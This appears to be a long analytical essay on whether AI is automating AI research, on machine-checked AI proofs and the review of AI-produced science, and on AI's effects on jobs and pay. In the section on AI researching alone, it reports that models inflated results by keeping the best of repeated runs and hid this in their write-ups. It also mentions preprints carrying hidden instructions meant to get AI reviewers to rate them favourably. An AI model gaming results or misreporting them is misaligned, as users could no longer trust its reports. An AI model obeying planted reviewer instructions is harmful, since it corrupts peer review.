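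Cotra's third step also supports the sceptics' case. Keeping up the new pace requires more labour each month, and Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, so AI has to keep improving as a researcher just to prevent a slowdown. For progress to accelerate again, AI has to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. This is the condition λ/β > 1, with computing as an extra constraint.

### AI left to do research alone

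*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI can carry out a whole project without people. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Epoch AI chose SDPO because both models had finished training before the SDPO paper appeared. Each model received a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, but no internet access.

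GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, or 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to Owen's full report of the same title.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method has no effect and chance moves its score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better on average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Someone who wanted to use this research would have had to check all of it, which would have taken up much of the time saved.

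Epoch AI also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short in a separate trial where it was given the text of the paper. In these trials, access to a published method, whether through training or from the text itself, wasn't enough for the models to get its full benefit.

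Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended research in July 2026. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave each question to an agent with thousands of dollars of computing and six days to write a paper. The same researchers reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The agents had done all the engineering without human help but had made no substantial progress on the questions.

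In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the researchers, report that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them after weak tests on poor or artificial data. The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and never seriously changed course afterwards. In their own automated reviews, they caught many of the faults that the experts later found, but they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

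Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are prominent sceptics about explosive AI progress, and they recruited some colleagues who disagree with them. Some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, might disappear with better software around the same model.

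### Why both sets of findings can be right

METR measured a company in which people and AI work together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues measured AI on its own. A company can gain a great deal from an AI that does excellent engineering and has poor research judgment, provided that people supply the judgment. Suppose engineering takes up 90 percent of researchers' time and AI makes it a hundred times faster. By Amdahl's formula, the researchers as a whole become

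1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9 times faster.

That is close to Cotra's estimate, even though the AI in this example can't do the remaining tenth of the work. But even infinitely fast engineering would make the company only ten times faster. It can speed up more than that only if AI also takes over some of the judgment.

METR's findings support this division of labour. Bot Mutiny reports that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". The progress METR measured was in scores on clearly specified tasks, which developers can improve by having agents make many small changes and keep whatever works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick progress of this sort but doubt that it will lead to an explosion.

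Timing may explain part of the difference, because the agents in the July and October tests ran on models that were already public, while Anthropic's staff had newer ones. Companies can also use far more computing power on a problem than Epoch AI did. I think the division of labour matters most, because GPT-6 Astra was much newer than Sol and still didn't finish the job even when it already knew the method.

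### From AI research to everything else

If AI learns to run the whole research process, its lead over experts in AI research will grow, but its lead over surgeons or diplomats might not. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that it mostly won't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Reed observes that models get good at what they can practise. The internet holds millions of programs, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed says Claude could write persuasively about the card game Dominion but wasn't very good at playing it. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that no public archive records how founders actually raise money from investors.

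A thousand automated researchers in a data centre could raise their models' scores on every available test without making the models better at the jobs those tests are meant to represent. Reed cites a popular programming benchmark on which human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Researchers can check a programming benchmark by asking maintainers, but they have no comparable way to check a test of how well a model would govern a country until the model tries to govern one.

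Reed argues that a model can't learn from data that doesn't exist, so the usual reply that better algorithms will need less data doesn't solve the problem. Simulated practice has a similar problem, because the simulator's designers must already know what success looks like. For products and negotiations, Reed makes Hayek's point that the information arises only when real people make choices. For example, nobody can simulate a customer's reaction to a new product before the customer knows what it will be.

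A better reply is that an AI doesn't need to know a job in advance if it can learn quickly once it starts. Dario Amodei expects progress in AI research to make other abilities much easier to acquire, and thinks it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into ten. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could develop such a fast learner, because they couldn't test it on a realistic variety of problems.

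Models have become better learners since Reed published his essay in May 2026. By October, several were improving substantially over ten games of *Earthborne Rangers*, which is close to what Reed said they lacked. But a game gives a clear score within hours, so this evidence doesn't cover jobs where success takes years to appear or where people disagree about what counts as success.

*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, gives a rough comparison across fields and reports that by August the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat. The discovery of optimizations, such as faster ways to carry out a computation, had not accelerated dramatically. This last result fits poorly with a simple version of Reed's theory, since optimizations are easy to score. Perhaps people had already found most of the easy ones.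 The note also covers only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reason to keep improvements to their own software secret.

Reed's argument is persuasive against the idea that an isolated data centre could master every profession in a few months, but it is weaker over several years. AI companies already sell their models to hospitals, banks and law firms, so they don't have to improve in isolation. They can also buy data from professional practice or enter an industry themselves. The lead would then spread one field after another, as fast as companies deploy the models. Reed himself doesn't expect the world to look normal in 50 years.

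### How soon?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known account of a fast loop in April 2025. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI double the pace of a leading company's algorithmic progress during 2026 and triple it in January 2027. Systems better than the best human programmers arrive in March 2027, and general superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The scenario therefore assumes that the experiments and the judgment keep up, and that skill at AI research carries over to other fields.

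In late 2025 the *AI 2027* team moved its estimates later. But in November 2026, after METR's assessment, Mowshowitz wrote that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. If Cotra is right that doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, Anthropic had nearly reached the scenario's January 2027 pace by October. Cotra's naive extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside forecasters, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.

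Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on automation instead. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending either trend assumes that AI can take over decisions as smoothly as it took over engineering. But forecasters have recently been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

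## Can human experts still check and direct the science that AI produces?

As AI systems do more of the research, people need a way to decide which results to rely on. The biggest test so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step, but didn't publish a paper explaining the proof.

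### The Riemann proof

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to complex numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, should lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros control how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Lowell Schoenfeld worked out in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the standard estimate by less than

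√x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 up. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is within 1.1 million of that.

According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the argument has three steps:

1. Put an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, throughout ranges of numbers as far out as one likes.
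2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would contradict this bound.
3. Use a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, to rule out zeros on the left too.

The first step is the hard one and uses long chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says he set the direction and Claude proposed the chains, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026).

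The proof is probably the best evidence yet that wide knowledge helps with discovery. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge admits to having little mastery of one of the main areas it uses. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao had said on a podcast that the problem needed something beyond current AI.

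### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Mathematicians normally skip most of the steps, because writing them all out would take too long, and rely on expert referees to notice mistakes.

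Expert checking can work badly when a proof is very long. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write out every step for a computer to check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that this took about 20 work-years. This year AI wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The only code that people at Anthropic wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

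Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers for the Riemann proof:

1. **Does the formal statement mean the right thing?** Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it there.
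2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement, and not a slightly altered one?** Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. **Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean?** Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

All this took about a day, mostly to organise people and powerful computers. One checker took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026).

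Claude wrote con-leche, one of the proof checkers, so an AI helped to check its own work. But con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. Other people wrote several of the remaining checkers, and anyone who distrusts them all can write another.

A successful check means that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. People therefore don't have to read 17 million lines, but they do have to read the statement. Buzzard shows how easily a statement can be wrong with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false.

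The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had the definitions it needed. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all. Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and this was true for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the code covered the main result.

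### What mathematicians understand so far

Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that he had padded it as a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Even the shorter version is more than anyone will read.

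The proof has already shrunk to less than a two-hundredth of its original length. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000 lines. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he checked the compact version and found that it proves the same theorems.

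Explaining the proof has been slower. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The Lean proof is complete, so these gaps are only in the explanation. Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* on 2 December, but it also leaves out an essential arithmetic bound. The day before, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

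For some purposes, it hardly matters that mathematicians don't understand the proof yet. Number theorists had published many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and they can now drop the "if" without reading Alpöge's code. Understanding matters more for finding the next theorem, because mathematicians learn from a proof which methods might work elsewhere. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) tells students that understanding is the goal, and thinks those who want it have much to look forward to.

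In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading formalizers worry about calls to translate all of mathematics into code as quickly as possible. They warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Fields without a proof checker

In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, Neuroskeptic (2026) responds to the news as a neuroscientist, whose field depends on experiments and data. No program can verify a paper about the brain by checking that its conclusion follows from axioms. Other scientists have to repeat the experiment, which may take years, and a failed repeat may only mean that they did something differently.

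Automated laboratories can speed up experiments, but someone still has to interpret the results. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the lab hadn't discovered any new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the computer had predicted. The software had misinterpreted the X-ray patterns. The claim failed Buzzard's first and third questions because the evidence didn't match it, and it took specialists to notice the mismatch.

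Checking AI's work in physics is sometimes closer to checking it in mathematics. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an AI-designed gravitational-wave detector that is better than human designs for reasons nobody understood. Physicists could test the design in a simulation before they could explain it, because the relevant equations are well known. But a simulation can't show whether engineers could build the detector, and no equations describe a cell or an economy nearly as reliably.

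The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, the gap between fields that have such tests and fields that don't will widen.

### More papers than people can review

AI has made papers faster to write, but in most fields they take as long to check as before. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its staff called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), and reported more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions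 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap doesn't affect anyone who was posting one or two papers a month, and five co-authors who take turns submitting can still post ten a month.

Suppose every October paper went to two reviewers, who spent five hours each. They would need

42,152 × 2 × 5 ≈ 420,000 hours,

or more than 2,600 people reviewing full-time. Reviewers have also lost a useful shortcut. In December 2025 Keigo Kusumegi, Yian Yin and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers who started writing with language models posted 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing had been a sign of a better paper, but among AI-assisted papers it was a sign of a worse one.

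AI could do some of the reviewing. In a 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, about 31 percent of GPT-4's comments on papers in Nature journals matched a point made by a human reviewer. Two human reviewers agreed about as often, at 29 percent. But raising the same points as a person is easier than finding serious errors. In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of them, and only 6 percent of the errors it reported were among the 91. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed.

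Both studies used models that are now far out of date. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different Riemann proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo says the draft is far from ready. No human referee could have read 940 pages that fast, but one case doesn't show how many false alarms readers using AI raise.

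Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably.

### Is science already speeding up?

Noah Smith's *A golden age of science is coming* (October 2026) argues for the claim in its title, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued the same in a lecture that month. They are clearly right about mathematics. In other fields, whether they are right depends on what stage a result must reach before it counts.

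Drugs are the clearest example. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a target in the body and a molecule, rentosertib, to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but doctors need larger and longer trials before they can rely on the drug. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of human trials, which mostly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the usual rate. They had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent of the time, which is no better than usual. The second figure could easily change because it is based on only ten molecules.

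| Result | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, Jacobian counterexample | Finished, and anyone can repeat the check |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Finished, after large trials of a drug that already existed |
| Rentosertib for lung scarring | One small trial in patients |
| GPT-4's drug pairs for breast cancer | Cells in a dish |
| A molecular biology "discovery" by 950 Claude agents | Announced by Anthropic in September 2026 |

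MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports critics' argument that it is misleading to present the AI as the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools.

Even claims that AI speeds up science need checking. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint from a doctoral student at MIT, reported that scientists with an AI tool had discovered 44 percent more materials. Prominent economists praised the paper, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data.

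### Who chooses the questions?

So far, people still mostly check and direct the science that AI produces. The astrophysicist Adam Frank points out that people gave AI systems both the mathematical problems and the history of earlier work on them (Frank 2026, *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*). Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since childhood, and he worked with Claude for months. According to Quanta Magazine (Torres), OpenAI's October results took much less guidance, and most came from a single prompt.

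AI can also find results its users weren't looking for. In August, Anthropic staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it produced a partial result nobody had requested, offered to write a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. People had still chosen the topic. If AI starts choosing topics too, experts will have to decide which of many unrequested results deserve their time. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, wants mathematicians to rethink which questions and answers matter, with people at the centre.

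Clark has proposed a new field for interpreting the science that machines produce. The work of Rubinstein, Holtz and Sernau gives a fair idea of what it might look like. But Rubinstein and Sernau both used AI to make an AI's proof easier to follow, and an AI's explanation can be wrong. In mathematics, they can compare the explanation with the Lean code. A biologist who asks a model to explain another model's theory may get a clear, convincing and false answer, and would need an experiment to discover that it was false.

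If nobody does this work, most people will depend on "a small circle of insiders" (VandeHei, 2026, *Post-Comprehensible AI*). Few people could follow advanced mathematics before AI either, and anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the Riemann check, but fewer people could produce the next proof. Persiflage wonders how much of Alpöge's success came from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. If access matters most, the companies that own the models will have a large say in which problems AI works on.

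### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Research can also become less varied even when people make every decision. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent smaller, and follow-on engagement between scientists was 22 percent lower. The researchers think AI draws people towards subjects with plenty of data.

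The study can't prove that AI caused the narrowing, and most of its papers used older kinds of machine learning, not language models. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who wrote with language models cited more varied work, including more books and more recent, less-cited papers. Both findings can be true, because scientists can read more widely while studying a narrower range of topics. This also fits Nee and colleagues' finding of slightly narrower topics but no less varied sources.

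Letting models propose the questions might narrow research further. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had a model generate 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. Experts rated the best AI ideas as more original than those of human researchers. Then 43 researchers were each assigned an idea from a person or a model and spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the AI ideas' scores fell much further than the human ones', and their lead disappeared. Newer models may have better ideas, but reviewers could tell how good the earlier ones were only after researchers had carried them out.

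## What happens to the value of human expertise in the economy?

Even if people still choose the questions and check the answers, AI may change how much employers will pay for their knowledge. Pay depends on scarcity as well as skill. A cardiologist earns a lot partly because few people can do her job. An AI system that made the job easier could let her treat more patients and still lower her pay, because more people could then do it.

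### Which part of the job the machine takes

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson turn this idea into a model. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that a worker must be able to do every task in it that a machine doesn't do. They also assume that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse.

Computers took over the hard part of inventory clerks' work, such as tracking stock and working out prices, and left counting and shelving. Suppose an inventory clerk's three tasks have difficulties of 2, 3 and 6 on a scale of 10, and people's abilities are spread evenly along that scale. Only 40 percent of people can do the whole job, but 70 percent can once a machine does the hardest task. For accounting clerks, software took over filing and simple arithmetic and left harder problems, such as accounts that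 don't match. The table shows what happened to both jobs in the United States, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |

Losing the easy tasks doesn't disqualify accounting clerks who could already do the hard ones. In the model, clerks' pay rises because they now spend the whole day on work that few people can do, and their numbers fall because too few people qualify for such a job. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the numbers could also plausibly have fallen because each clerk got through more work and employers ran out of accounts to reconcile.

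In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) tested their model on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. To avoid judging each job's expertise themselves, they used the wording of official task descriptions, treating rare words that belong to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, as signs of expertise. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Pay rose by 18 percent when the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much occupations typically differ, while employment tended to fall. Occupations that simply gained more tasks tended to gain both jobs and pay. These are correlations from a period when programmers had to spell out every step a computer took, so AI's effects may not follow the same pattern.

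Autor and Thompson apply the model to software engineers. Writing routine code is a chore for a senior engineer but the main skill of a junior one. If AI writes that code, the model predicts higher pay for senior engineers, and lower pay but perhaps more jobs for newcomers. In medicine, AI diagnosis could reduce doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners do work that only doctors do now. Automation can also lower the expertise an occupation requires and later raise it. Inventory systems made Amazon's warehouse jobs simpler, but if robots take over the lifting, the remaining jobs may need more training.

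### An assistant or a colleague

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a whole firm instead of a single occupation. Less knowledgeable people, called workers, attempt each job first. If a worker gets stuck, a more knowledgeable "solver" helps, which takes some of the solver's time. This keeps the most knowledgeable people away from routine work.

Suppose each junior lawyer in a firm handles ten contracts a week and gets stuck on four, and a senior lawyer needs an hour to sort out each one. In a 40-hour week, she can support ten juniors, who complete 100 contracts. If an AI system with a junior's knowledge can work alone, she can have it draft the 100 contracts and sort out the 40 it gets stuck on. She gains if the system costs less than the ten juniors' salaries. The juniors then have a cheaper competitor, and they also lose her help because she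 earns more by spending her time on the AI's contracts.

Now suppose the AI knows as much as she does but can only give advice. The juniors gain because they can ask it instead of her and it can't take their contracts, but she loses much of what made her valuable.

| AI system | People who know least | People who know most |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as a worker | Lose | Gain |
| Works alone, knows as much as a solver | Gain | Gain |
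| Only advises | Do better than with AI that works alone | Do worse than with AI that works alone |

In the middle row, the least knowledgeable people get cheap help and the most knowledgeable get cheap assistants. Those in between do worse because some solvers have to go back to routine work. Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a law requiring a person to carry out every job would help the least knowledgeable but reduce total output.

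The model helps explain why studies of AI at work seem to conflict. In a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI tool that only suggested replies to customer-service staff raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent, and newer staff gained most. Other studies, in which AI did the routine work itself, found that it helped skilled people and replaced less skilled ones.

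The prediction that the most knowledgeable people gain from AI that works alone depends on the assumption that they still know things it doesn't. Ide and Talamàs mention an earlier textbook example in which machines match the most capable people, and differences in pay disappear because nobody's knowledge is scarce any more. That case is no longer far-fetched in parts of mathematics. Models of this kind also explain little about how people get from the old economy to the new one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly criticizes related models, which treat jobs as sets of tasks, for assuming that displaced workers move smoothly into other work.

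### Three expectations

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought people would remain useful for a while, because the tenth of a job that AI couldn't do would become very valuable, but that AI would eventually become too good and too cheap for this to last. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) recall in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

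Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a model's abilities from the products companies build with it, and both from the reorganisation of work around those products, which is slow. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

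Autor hopes AI will let people without elite training do work now reserved for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he presents this as something good policy could achieve, not as a forecast. He and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040. They also expect new kinds of expertise to appear. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that new work earns a premium because few people have mastered it yet. The people who earn this premium are seldom those whose old skills have lost value.

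### Jobs and pay so far

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses payroll records of millions of US workers up to June. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no sign of job losses across the economy as a whole. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed.

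The researchers call these patterns early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data. But they found that the declines were largest where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with a task.

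Two September 2026 studies of recent graduates seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (US Census Bureau working paper, 2026) found that for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

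Both findings can be right. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, a 5-point fall among them would lower the average for all graduates by only one point, which is hard to detect in a survey. Also, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a café is employed, but her lower earnings count in the Census Bureau's figures.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found the reverse of the payroll study. Edlich and Slok, who work at the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure by how people actually use Anthropic's Claude. They estimate that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the more exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid workers lost most, and top earners showed no significant effect. Some of that slowdown might have come without AI, because low-paid Americans had won unusually large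 raises just after the pandemic. The two studies also cover different workers, since Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations and the payroll study found its gap only among the young.

The payroll results best fit the first row of Ide and Talamàs's table, in which AI does routine work on its own and beginners lose out. They fit Autor and Thompson's prediction for junior engineers badly. Autor and Thompson expected lower pay and perhaps more jobs, but the results show fewer jobs at the same pay. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut wages, in which case pay could still fall later. Or AI may have taken over nearly the whole junior job, not just its hardest part.

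Amodei's five years run until 2030, and if he is right, we would expect to see the effect first in entry-level hiring. But experienced experts have not lost their jobs in large numbers, and sometimes employers want more of them. In Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, the economist Ilian Mihov points out that hospitals' demand for radiologists has risen because each of them can read far more scans with AI. Autor's hope has hardly been tested, since rules often still prevent nurse practitioners from making the diagnoses that AI could help them with.

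If companies hire fewer beginners, they may run short of experts later. Each company would rather hire people trained elsewhere, but they can't all do that. Autor and Thompson think apprenticeships, simulators and schemes like medical residencies could fill the gap if trained experts remain valuable enough. People who get this training may still learn less if they rely on AI throughout.

### Why high scores have had small effects

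Investors have reacted to AI much more than the rest of the economy has. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the autumn. Spending on data centres and their equipment had by then risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to US output. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimated effect to about 0.6 percent.

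These figures cover the building and financing of AI, not what people achieve with it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, left any productivity gains out of the calculation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". In July, according to Feng, he guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity grew by about 2.1 percent a year over that period, or about 14 percent in total, so AI would account for a very small share of the growth.

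Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In February he argued that a productivity take-off had begun, after growth roughly doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and Mihov says productivity growth slowed again in 2026.

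Small effects are compatible with very capable models, because the gain depends on how much work people use them for:

productivity gain ≈ share of working time in which people use AI × share of that time it saves.

If people use AI for a tenth of their working time and it saves a quarter of that, the gain is about 2.5 percent. Better test scores may increase the share of time AI saves, but they do little to increase how much of their working time people use it. About 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives, found that use was by then widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

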